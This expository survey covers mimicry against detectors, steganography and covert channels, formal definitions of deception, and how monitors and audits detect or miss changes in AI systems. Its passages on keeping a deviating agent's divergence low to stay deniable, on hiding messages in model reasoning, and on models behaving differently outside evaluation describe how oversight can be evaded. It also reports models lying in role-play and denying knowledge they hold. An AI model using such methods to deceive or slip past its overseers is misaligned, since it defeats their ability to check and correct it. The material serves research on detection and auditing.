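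Some features are harder to imitate than others. In *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2014) monitored events inside the processor, such as how often it mispredicted the next instruction. An attacker can choose system calls fairly freely but has little precise control over these events. Even so, mimicry reduced the detector's performance by up to 6.5%, under assumptions that favored the attacker. Tang and colleagues concluded that such a detector should not be the only defense.

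### Steganography

In steganography, a sender hides a message in an innocent-looking cover, such as a photograph or a text. A warden examines what the sender transmits and tries to tell whether it contains a hidden message. Christian Cachin proposed in 1998 to treat this as a statistical test between two distributions, one of innocent covers and one of covers with messages in them. A scheme is ε-secure if

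KL(innocent covers ‖ covers with messages) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. By the data-processing inequality, the limit applies to every test the warden might use.

A sender can still communicate under perfect security. Suppose the innocent covers are files of random bits. If the sender encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, the result is also random, so the sender can fill the whole file without changing its distribution. Only someone with the key can read the message. The encryption changes how the file relates to the key and the message, but the warden sees only the file.

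### Covert communication and the square-root law

In covert communication, a sender hides a transmission in the noise of a channel, such as a radio link, and a warden tries to find out whether the sender is transmitting at all. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, point out that in steganography the sender sees the cover before hiding anything in it, whereas in covert communication the channel adds the noise only after the sender has chosen the signal.

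A weak signal slightly raises the power that the warden measures. If the signal's power is a small share ρ of the noise power, each use of the channel adds about ρ²/4 nats of divergence and carries a payload proportional to ρ. Over n uses, the total divergence is about nρ²/4, so to keep it fixed the sender must reduce ρ in proportion to 1/√n. The total payload, which is proportional to nρ, then grows only as √n. Under this square-root law, 100 times the traffic carries only 10 times the hidden payload.

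*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact constant for Gaussian noise. If the receiver and the warden face equal noise and the total divergence is at most δ, the largest payload is about √(nδ) nats, or √(nδ)/log 2 bits. The table uses δ = 0.1. At that value, by Pinsker's inequality, a warden with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the transmission at most 27% of the time.

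| Uses of the channel | Signal power as a share of noise power | Hidden payload (bits) | Total divergence if the share stays at 0.63% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63% | 46 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.063% | 456 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.0063% | 4,562 | 1,000 |

A sender who kept the power constant could send 100 times as much in 100 times as many uses, but the warden would also have 100 times as much evidence.

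The same arithmetic applies to an agent that deviates a little at every step. The walker with the biased coin drifted 10 places in 100 steps at a total divergence of 0.5 nats. To stay at 0.5 nats over 10,000 steps, the walker would have to reduce the probability of heads from 0.55 to 0.505, and would then drift 100 places instead of the 1,000 expected at 0.55. In both cases, the drift at 0.5 nats equals one standard deviation of the fair walk. A limit on total divergence therefore allows a slow drift but keeps it comparable to what chance alone could produce.

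The warden can improve the odds of detection by removing noise. In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, the hidden signal accompanies public transmissions, and the warden subtracts as much of these as possible before testing what remains. The payload is proportional to the remaining noise power, so imperfect subtraction allows a larger payload.

The square-root law doesn't hold for every channel. Wang and colleagues give an example where a transmitter that is switched off produces zeros and ones with equal probability. When it is on, it can send either of two signals, each with a fixed probability of being received incorrectly. If it sends both equally often, the output is still half zeros and half ones, so the divergence is zero. With an error rate of 10%, the sender can transmit about 0.53 bits per use. The sender and receiver need to share a secret key, or the warden could decode the message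 too. But covert communication is impossible if every signal can cause an output that never occurs when the transmitter is off.

The payload can also grow in proportion to n if the warden is unsure what the noise looks like. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists this among several exceptions, including a friendly jammer who adds random interference. If the warden must allow for a range of noise levels, the transmission may fall within that range, so the law limits the payload only when the warden has a precise baseline. Similarly, an agent's deviation may pass as normal if its supervisor accepts any accident rate up to 20%.

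### Adversarial imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the imitating policy has no hidden aim. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. The policy learns from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a simulated car. A discriminator like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' method compares the policy with the expert, and the policy earns a reward for state–action pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Both improve during training until, ideally, the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

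With a perfect discriminator, this process reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from an even mixture of the two, and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the learner spends 1% of its time on something the expert never does, its KL divergence from the expert is infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0035 nats. A learner can therefore have a low Jensen–Shannon divergence and still occasionally take an action that the expert never would.

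Success also depends on what the discriminator sees. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin and the learner alternates between heads and tails. A discriminator that sees one toss at a time, with no record of earlier ones, cannot tell them apart. Seeing ten tosses in a row would give it strong evidence, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 512 chance of alternating perfectly over ten tosses.

### Matching features and matching distributions

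These cases differ in what the imitator has to match and in what it gains.

| Case | What the imitator matches | Who or what tests the match | What the imitator still achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoverfly | The cues that birds use | Birds that avoid wasps | Protection without a sting |
| Mimicry attack | Features of a program's normal behavior | An intrusion detector | The intruder's aim |
| Steganography | The distribution of innocent covers | A warden who knows that distribution | Delivery of a hidden message |
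| Covert communication | The distribution of the channel's noise | A warden who monitors the channel | Delivery of a hidden message, usually a short one |
| Adversarial imitation | The expert's occupancy measure | A discriminator trained alongside the policy | Performance close to the expert's |

Matching one feature of a robot's behavior is much easier than matching its whole distribution. Suppose a loyal delivery robot makes a Poisson-distributed number of deliveries each hour, with a mean of ten, and another robot makes exactly ten every hour. An inspector who records only the long-run average cannot distinguish them. But the loyal robot makes exactly ten deliveries in only 12.5% of hours, so an inspector who records each hour's count while watching the second robot gains 2.1 nats of evidence per hour and reaches a likelihood ratio of 500 to 1 after three hours. The second robot is therefore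 a successful mimic to an inspector who records only the average, even though its hourly counts have a large divergence from the loyal robot's.

A low-divergence policy may still be a poor mimic on particular occasions. The agent that seeks a one-in-a-million disaster keeps its divergence low, yet one in a hundred of its runs looks nothing like normal operation. Similarly, a hoverfly whose disguise failed in one of every hundred encounters with birds would survive most encounters, but a single failure could be fatal.

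Both kinds of match are limited to what the observer records. If both inspectors only count deliveries, neither will notice that a robot opens the parcels. In the four-state example, a supervisor who saw actions as well as states could detect the mixed policy much more easily than one who saw only states. So a policy that stays close to expected behavior is a mimic only with respect to certain observations, and recording another kind can expose it. Attackers who falsify sensor readings also take advantage of the difference between what a detector records and what a machine does.

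### Intrusion detectors that resist imitation

Two intrusion detectors from 2026 resist imitation by adding context. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An et al., 2026) ties a program's behavior to its identity. It uses logs of how processes, files and network connections interact. It learns how each named program normally behaves during a period without attacks, then raises an alarm if a program departs too far from its own profile or fits another program's profile better. A web server that starts to behave like a file-search tool is suspicious even though file searches are normal on that computer.

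Yan and colleagues tested this with a published mimicry method that adds innocent-looking activity to the logs of an attack. Detection remained stable. They explain that the added activity may be normal for the computer but unusual for the program, which can make the attack more conspicuous. They tested only one dataset and an attack method designed before their system. Detection was also stable at a low level. Without mimicry, the detector found only 19 of the 72 attack-related items in that dataset and raised 1,941 false alarms. Yan and colleagues use the alarms as starting points for language models, which look for what the detector missed.

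*IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for network traffic. Attackers can copy the predictable patterns in packet sizes, so the detector also examines which clients use which services and how. It compares each connection with others to the same service and to similar services, and each client with other clients, both within one service and across all of them. It raises an alarm if any of these comparisons shows a departure.

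They tested three types of evasion, one of which imitated the packet lengths and byte distribution of normal traffic. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The older detectors lost more than 66 points, while IDSMorph lost fewer than 2. In a month-long deployment, testers chose their own attacks and timing without telling the defenders, and IDSMorph scored almost 47 points higher than other methods.

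In both systems, the decisive information was how things were related, such as which program performed an action or how a client's connections fit together. An imitator who matches each piece of behavior separately can still get these relationships wrong. But the detectors also need a sound baseline. ProvAgent needs a period without attacks, while IDSMorph takes the largest group of similar connections or clients as normal and assumes that attackers control fewer than half the devices. If there were too many attackers, IDSMorph would classify attacks as normal. Large numbers would therefore help the attackers, whereas they harm hoverflies, because birds learn to attack striped insects when hoverflies are too common.

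### Detecting hidden content without a reference distribution

Sometimes no sound baseline is available. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model could in principle encode information there that a human reader or a monitor would miss. Applying Cachin's definition to this case requires a distribution of innocent reasoning. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which examples hide something. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models.

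They propose to measure what a text enables its readers to do. A receiver, who may know a hidden code, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it, both attempt a task with and without the text. The steganographic gap is

gap = receiver's gain from the text − sentinel's gain from the text

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap, which is 0 if both gain equally and 1 if only the receiver gains.

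In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips while using code words for heads and tails. Seeing the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a sentinel that knew some of the code words by 37 points, for a normalized gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of them. The gap shrank when sentinels had more time to reason, because they worked out the code more often. All these codes were artificial, since current models showed only early signs of such abilities.

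The method needs no reference distribution, so it can reveal a message even when the text has zero divergence from innocent text. Anwar and colleagues also recover the classical theory as a special case. Suppose the task is to tell whether a text contains a hidden message, the receiver always knows the answer, and the sentinel uses the best possible statistical test. The normalized gap then equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so perfectly secure steganography has a gap of 1.

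But the method needs a different comparison, between the sentinel and the receiver. If the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, a gap can appear even when nothing is hidden. The auditor also has to choose a task that the hidden information helps with. For example, a watermark identifying the company behind a model leaves no gap when the task is to solve a mathematics problem. Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite set of tasks can reveal every possible hidden message, although adding tasks never weakens the audit.

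A gap of zero doesn't show that a model behaves well, either. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on the loans from the summaries alone. The training data was biased by nationality, and the model learned to convey nationality through a positive or negative tone without mentioning it. The sentinel could use the tone just as well as the receiver could, so the method found no steganography in the biased summaries.

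## Is closeness to expected behavior the same thing as deception?

In the control-theory work described so far, a deceptive agent deviates from its reference policy while keeping its trajectory divergence low. Philosophers, game theorists and biologists instead define deception by its effect on what someone believes and the reason for that effect. The drone operator is deceptive under both definitions, because the operator saves the battery while the supervisor still believes the drone is flying fast. But an agent can deceive someone by doing exactly what its supervisor expects, and it can depart from expected behavior without deceiving anyone.

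### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon reviews the philosophical debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. On the traditional definition, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A failed attempt is not deception. The deceiver doesn't have to say anything false, or anything at all. Someone can pack a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief, or truthfully tell a distrustful rival "I'm going to Pinsk" so that the rival concludes it must be Minsk.

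Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Suppose Steffi wrongly believes there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul so. One dictionary defines "deceive" as "cause to believe what is false", and by that definition she has deceived him. Many philosophers say she has only misled him, but some, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, think deception can be unintentional.

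Philosophers also disagree about what the deceiver must believe. If Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe without knowing whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, some philosophers would say that he deceived her, although he never believed the bridge was dangerous. The method may matter too. Several argue that giving someone a false belief with a drug is not deception, but that writing a misleading book is, because the book gives the reader false evidence.

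Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deception, and this dispute bears most directly on the distance measure. Many accept that a person can deceive by sustaining a false belief that the victim would otherwise have given up. Chisholm and Feehan also count preventing someone from learning a truth, for example by hiding part of a newspaper. Mahon objects that this leaves the victim ignorant rather than mistaken. An agent that stays close to its reference policy mainly withholds evidence. This sustains a false belief if the supervisor already believes that the agent is loyal, but it may only keep the supervisor ignorant if the supervisor has no opinion.

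### Belief and intention defined by behavior

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned the traditional definition into a formal one for AI systems. They used structural causal games, which add a diagram of causes and effects to the players, choices and payoffs of game theory. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- The agent intentionally causes the target's decision.
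- The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
- The agent does not believe the proposition.

The definition refers to behavior, not to inner states. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that it is false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the agent would be just as willing to follow the other policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway. When Starace and colleagues apply the definition to algorithms, they exclude bugs and hallucinations.

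*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaler. An honest signaler would defend when strong and retreat when weak. But the signaler gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and only 1 for choosing the action that suits its strength, so it does best to defend every time. The opponent then attacks only if the signaler retreats.

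A weak signaler that defends meets all three conditions. The opponent acts as though the signaler were strong, but would attack if it knew the signaler was weak. The signaler does not believe it is strong. It defends to prevent an attack, since it would rather retreat if the opponent were certain not to attack.

In their other game, a signaler sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, then reports a number to a player who bets on what the signaler saw. The signaler usually gains when the player is right. One time in ten, it gains more if the player bets on the next number (with 0 following 2), so it reports that number instead. The player still does best by trusting every report.

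### Deception without intentions

Biologists describe some fireflies as deceptive, though fireflies probably have no intentions. In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that covers such cases. A signal is misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state of the world or raises it for a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

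Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept Skyrms's general idea but find his definition too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your probabilities change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is wrong, and its probability has risen, so Skyrms's rule counts the evidence as misleading even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They also drop the condition that the receiver loses, because people tell white lies for the listener's benefit. They keep the condition that the sender benefits, since it explains why the misleading signal is no accident. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that Skyrms's theory classifies some perfectly cooperative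 signaling as deceptive.

*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (Krstić, 2023) defines deception by its function instead of by its benefit to the sender. Behavior is deceptive if its function is to mislead, and its function is whatever it did in the past that caused it to spread or persist. Low-ranking male Kitui monkeys sometimes give a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join their group. The others flee into the trees, and the stranger stays out. This is deception even if the monkey has no intentions, but the same call is only an error if the monkey has mistaken a bush for a leopard. Krstić argues that people, too, can deceive without intending to mislead.

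These definitions differ on whether the signaler in the war game is deceptive. If the opponent knows that the signaler always defends, seeing it defend provides no information, so the opponent's probability that it is strong stays at 0.9. Fallis and Lewis would call the signal uninformative rather than misleading, so it is not deceptive by their definition, but it is by Ward and colleagues'. If the opponent expects the honest policy, seeing the signaler defend raises the probability from 0.9 to 1, so a weak signaler that defends misleads the opponent under both definitions.

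A similar problem arises with mimicry. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once males have adapted to this, the flash raises the probability of a mate and of a predator by the same proportion. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, notes that the likelihood ratio between the two is then 1, and asks whether the predator's flash is still deceptive. Fallis and Lewis at first concluded that it was not, although they agreed that it seemed deceptive. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they later proposed a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the male. Under the distance measure, a perfect copy has zero divergence from a real mating flash, whatever the male has learned to expect.

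### Distance and deception compared

In the betting game, an agent can deceive at zero distance from expected behavior. This can happen when a supervisor expects honest reports and sees only the reports, not the true numbers. Under both the honest and the deceptive policy, each number appears a third of the time and the reports are independent, so the divergence is zero. But under the deceptive policy, one report in ten is false, and each false report lowers the player's probability for the true number from 1/3 to 0.1, which is deception by both the causal and the signaling definitions. The supervisor therefore can't distinguish an honest agent from a deceptive one by closeness alone.

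In the war game, the policy of always defending diverges from the honest policy by log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats per game. If only one signaler in a hundred were weak, the divergence would be 0.010 nats. It falls because there are fewer occasions for deception, but each deception is as complete as before.

Honest behavior can also be far from what a supervisor expects:

- **An announced change.** The drone operator tells the supervisor in advance that the drone will fly in battery-saving mode. The supervisor has no false belief, but the divergence from the original order is the same as if the operator had said nothing. It falls only if the supervisor revises the reference policy.
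- **A mistake.** Suppose the monkeys normally hear a leopard alarm in one hour out of a hundred. A male who is certain to call because he has mistaken a bush for a leopard departs from this by log 100, or 4.6 nats.
- **A better method.** A delivery robot finds a shortcut and records it in a log that its owner reads. If the expected route was fixed, the divergence is infinite.

A monkey that gives the same alarm to keep out a rival also has a divergence of 4.6 nats, but it is deceiving the group. A listener who hears only the call cannot tell this monkey from the mistaken one.

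Some deception works only if the behavior is conspicuous. The packed bag fools the thief only if the thief notices it. If the householder normally leaves with a packed bag on one day in fifty, then being certain to do so on a chosen day has a divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats, from normal behavior. The thief correctly infers that the day is unusual but is wrong about why. A detour past a decoy works the same way. In the two-goal example, the detour was infinitely far from both reference policies, yet it shifted the goal posterior toward the wrong goal.

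### When the expected behavior is itself misleading

A salesperson who reads a false claim from the employer's script is doing exactly what the employer expects, so the measured divergence is zero. This does not deceive the employer, but it may deceive the customers. The measure compares behavior with the supervisor's expectations, but the person deceived may be someone else.

Even a victim who knows the sender's policy can be misled. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species with equal numbers of terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic females. A terrestrial female signals "terrestrial" with probability 7/9 and "amphibious" with probability 2/9. An amphibious female does the reverse, and an aquatic female always signals her true type. The males have adapted to these frequencies.

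When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the male lowers his probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. He takes her to the beach, which is worth 10 points to her and 8 to him. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, which is worth 2 points to her and 10 to him. She has misled him and benefited, even though she and every other female followed exactly the strategy that the males expect.

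Signaling theorists such as Skyrms sometimes use KL divergence to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another, but they apply it to different distributions. If the first set gives the true state a probability of 1 and the second set is the receiver's probabilities, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the receiver's probability for the true state. In this example, the divergence rises from 1.10 to 1.50 nats, so the male's beliefs move away from the truth while the female's behavior stays at zero distance from expectation.

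Gregory McWhirter's 2016 signaling theory is the closest to the distance measure. It defines deception as using a signal differently from the rest of the population and benefiting from it. Fallis and Lewis object that the amphibious female deceives while using the signal as everyone else does, and that a sender can differ from the population by being more informative. Suppose most females always signal "not purely aquatic" when they are terrestrial or amphibious, and half the time when they are aquatic. A female who never gives this signal when she is aquatic departs from the population's strategy by 0.23 nats per encounter, counting her type and signal together, but all her signals make the male's probabilities more accurate.

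### What the distance does measure

Closeness to expected behavior is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. It measures how deniable a deviation is to a given supervisor, meaning how well the claim "I followed the reference policy" explains what that supervisor saw. In the war game, a supervisor who expects the honest policy and sees only the actions must see the signaler defend 44 times in a row before the evidence against it reaches 100 to 1. A supervisor who also sees the signaler's strength can refute its denial the first time it defends while weak.

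An agent can have plausible deniability without deceiving anyone. Suppose a supervisor is already 90% sure that the agent is deviating, then sees behavior that is equally likely under the reference policy and the deviating one. The behavior is no evidence either way, so the supervisor remains 90% sure. Low divergence contributes to deception only when other conditions also hold. In the supervisory-control problem, the agent does deviate, and it chooses its policy to look compliant. If the supervisor also starts out trusting the agent, low divergence helps preserve one false belief, that the agent followed the reference policy.

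The measure has practical advantages over the definitions. It requires no claims about mental states, it is often easy to compute, and it reflects the evidence that the best possible detector would use. Sahbane and colleagues' program can compute Ward and colleagues' definition, but it has to check every possible situation in a game. The program helped agents learn the best honest policy in two small games, but Sahbane and colleagues warn that such checks might become intractable in realistic problems.

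Researchers can also define deception in terms of false beliefs and still detect it by its distance from expected behavior. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) defines a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives its victim false beliefs, and proposes anomaly detection as a defense.

### Why beliefs are hard to attribute to language models

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

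Much misleading behavior doesn't require any idea of what the target will believe. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a predator is watching, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door just because whining has got it into the garden before, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. To tell these last two cases apart, an experimenter has to change what the target believes and see whether the behavior changes too. If the dog keeps whining at a clearly skeptical owner, it has probably learned a habit.

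Experiments of this kind are difficult with language models because changing the prompt can change the model's beliefs or lead it to play a part. Smith and colleagues give three examples:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent who had to cover up a security breach, lied to the president but described its own posture and gaze like a character in a novel. When told to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always dropped such parts.
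- When told that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was hard to talk out of it. Smith and colleagues think that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were sincere.
- A user asked Gemma 3 27B for a one-letter answer and said that the correct letter would help to build a weapon. The model often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model intent on deceiving the user would hardly do.

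Researchers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or escape, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so researchers can't use other behavior to tell which of two contradictory statements it believes.

This uncertainty also affects the rival definitions. Ward and colleagues' test depends on how an agent would act if it observed something different, but a new prompt may change more than the one belief in question. To apply the signaling definitions, a researcher must know what benefits the sender. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without reference to intentions, as signals that cause false beliefs leading to outcomes aligned with the system's objectives. A researcher still has to identify those objectives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is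 stricter, requiring that a deceptive system privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone. It recommends caution with the word "deception" when researchers cannot show this.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how outcomes alone can mislead a researcher. A system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it will trade and conceal the trade in a quarter of runs, although nothing in it selects concealment for its effect. Shkolnikov proposes comparing denials of real trades, which protect the gains, with admissions of trades that never happened, which bring no advantage. If a model favors only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone influences its choice. In experiments with two families of models, Shkolnikov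 found some deceptive-looking behavior without the supposed mechanism, but also that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for deception.

The problem extends to models that researchers have trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The researchers examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed their statements were false. They then trained 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One of these models writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

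Three detectors that do not read this reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 (0.5 is chance) when the original models lied on instruction, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the newly trained models. On these models, a detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

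Smith and colleagues consider purely behavioral tests a promising alternative, such as measuring whether a model behaves differently when it is more obvious that it is being tested, but they note that such a test would not strictly be a deception detector. The distance measure is not strictly one either, because Gemini's claim to be Qwen is equally far from its usual answer whether the model is lying, playing a part or sincerely mistaken.

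## What can a monitor that compares behavior with a baseline catch?

A behavior-matching monitor compares what an AI system does with a baseline and flags large departures. Some monitors compare a whole model with an earlier version to detect changes in behavior, while others compare each run of an AI agent with normal runs. The system in *TrajAD* (2026), for instance, checks an agent's run as it happens and halts the agent before its next step if it finds an anomaly.

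These monitors are good at detecting changes that affect much of a system's behavior. Recent research has made such tests efficient and given them firm guarantees on their error rates. The monitors are much worse at detecting deviations that are rare, occur outside the tested situations, or are already present in the baseline.

### Detecting a changed language model

Customers usually reach a language model through a company's online interface and cannot see which version answers them. The company may update the model, compress it to save money or change its hidden instructions without telling them. Faults can also change how the model behaves. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected the problem, although at its peak it affected 16% of requests to one model.

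A monitor can detect a change by comparing large samples of text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets. The researchers measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions and not just their averages. Simple features were enough to distinguish the models. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so they divided the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 features and an overall rate of 5%, for example, the limit for each feature is 0.25%.

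The test costs far less if the interface also reveals the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared average log-probabilities, requesting only one token of output each time. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

Many interfaces hide these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to its minimum. On most prompts the model then always gives the same token, and a small change to the model makes no visible difference. On a tied prompt the model switches between the two tokens, and even a tiny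 change can break the tie so that only one of them appears.

If the unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time and the changed model always picks the first, each token sampled from the changed model adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence. Seven tokens give a likelihood ratio of more than 100 to 1. Dima and colleagues needed thousands of texts partly because they didn't choose prompts for their sensitivity to the change.

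With five such prompts and three tokens from each, the method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only the output scored 0.61. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced one model with an entirely different one.

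### Audits that can stop at any time

A monitor that runs every hour can raise several false alarms a year even if it is rarely wrong on any one check. If a tied prompt gives each of its two tokens half the time, three tokens from an unchanged model are all the same with probability 1/4. The chance that this happens on all five prompts at once is 1 in 1,024. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it happened would produce eight or nine false alarms over a year of hourly checks.

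Anytime-valid tests, like Wald's one-sided sequential test, avoid this by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) builds one as a betting game. The old and new models get the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the models, then bets on the next batch. It starts with a wealth of 1, and the test reports a change if this wealth reaches 20. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

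Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

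An auditor may also want to choose each new test case based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows this by testing two opposing claims. The first is that the system reaches a target performance on every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, and rejecting it exposes a weakness. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a group that falls short. If this claim is rejected, the system has passed this particular audit.

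Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a program that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators in 88% of cases overall, above the target of 83%, but in only 58% of cases in the worst category. An auditor who sampled cases at random and looked only at the average would find nothing wrong. Each case in the worst category adds 0.17 nats of evidence that the program misses the target there, so an auditor who knew to sample that category could reach 20-to-1 evidence after about 17 cases on average. Zhou and colleagues report that some audits in their experiments needed as few as 20 cases.

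Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is guaranteed, given enough cases, to find a failing group whenever one exists. In their simulations, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failing group.

### Why an unknown alternative makes testing harder

The Neyman–Pearson test needs a known deviation, but a monitor for AI systems has to look for deviations that nobody has described. No single test is best against all of them. For example, a test designed to detect a coin that favors heads will flag a coin that favors tails less often than it flags a fair coin.

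A monitor can test for several alternatives at once. If it gives equal weight to "55% heads" and "55% tails", the weight on the wrong alternative is wasted, which halves the evidence, a loss of 0.69 nats. At 0.005 nats per toss, the average number of tosses needed for 100-to-1 evidence rises from about 920 to 1,060. With 1,000 equally weighted alternatives, of which only one fits the coin, it rises to about 2,300.

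The test with tied prompts also provides weaker evidence when the tester doesn't know which token the changed model would give on each prompt. Fifteen matching tokens then provide evidence of 1,024 to 1, instead of 32,768 to 1.

Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, proves exactly when a single test can eventually detect every alternative in a set while limiting false alarms. Such a test exists if and only if there is a numbered list of events, possibly infinite, each observable in a finite sample, such that every alternative makes at least one of them more probable than any normal behavior does. When such a list exists, the average number of observations needed grows only with log(1/α), where α is the permitted false-alarm probability, but the rate of growth depends on the alternative. Ramdas also gives examples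 where no single test can be as fast against each alternative as a test designed for it.

The theorem assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and it describes what an ideal test could do. The audit by Richter and colleagues uses only the scores it is given, so a toxicity audit cannot detect a change that leaves toxicity scores the same. They say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors, and that researchers still lack good ways to score some important behaviors, including deception.

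### Situations the evaluation leaves out

An evaluation covers a limited set of situations, and a model may behave differently in others. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for the case where models with different aims or norms produce identical distributions of everything an evaluator can observe. The paper's main theorem makes three assumptions:

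- The evaluator sees behavior in only a finite set of situations.
- A model's behavior may depend on signals that are correlated with being evaluated.
- There are two models with different aims that behave identically throughout the evaluation and differently elsewhere.

No test based on the evaluation can then tell the two models apart. The probability of any record of the evaluation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses. Both are the same for the two models, so every possible record is equally likely under either. The total variation distance between the two distributions of records is therefore zero, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

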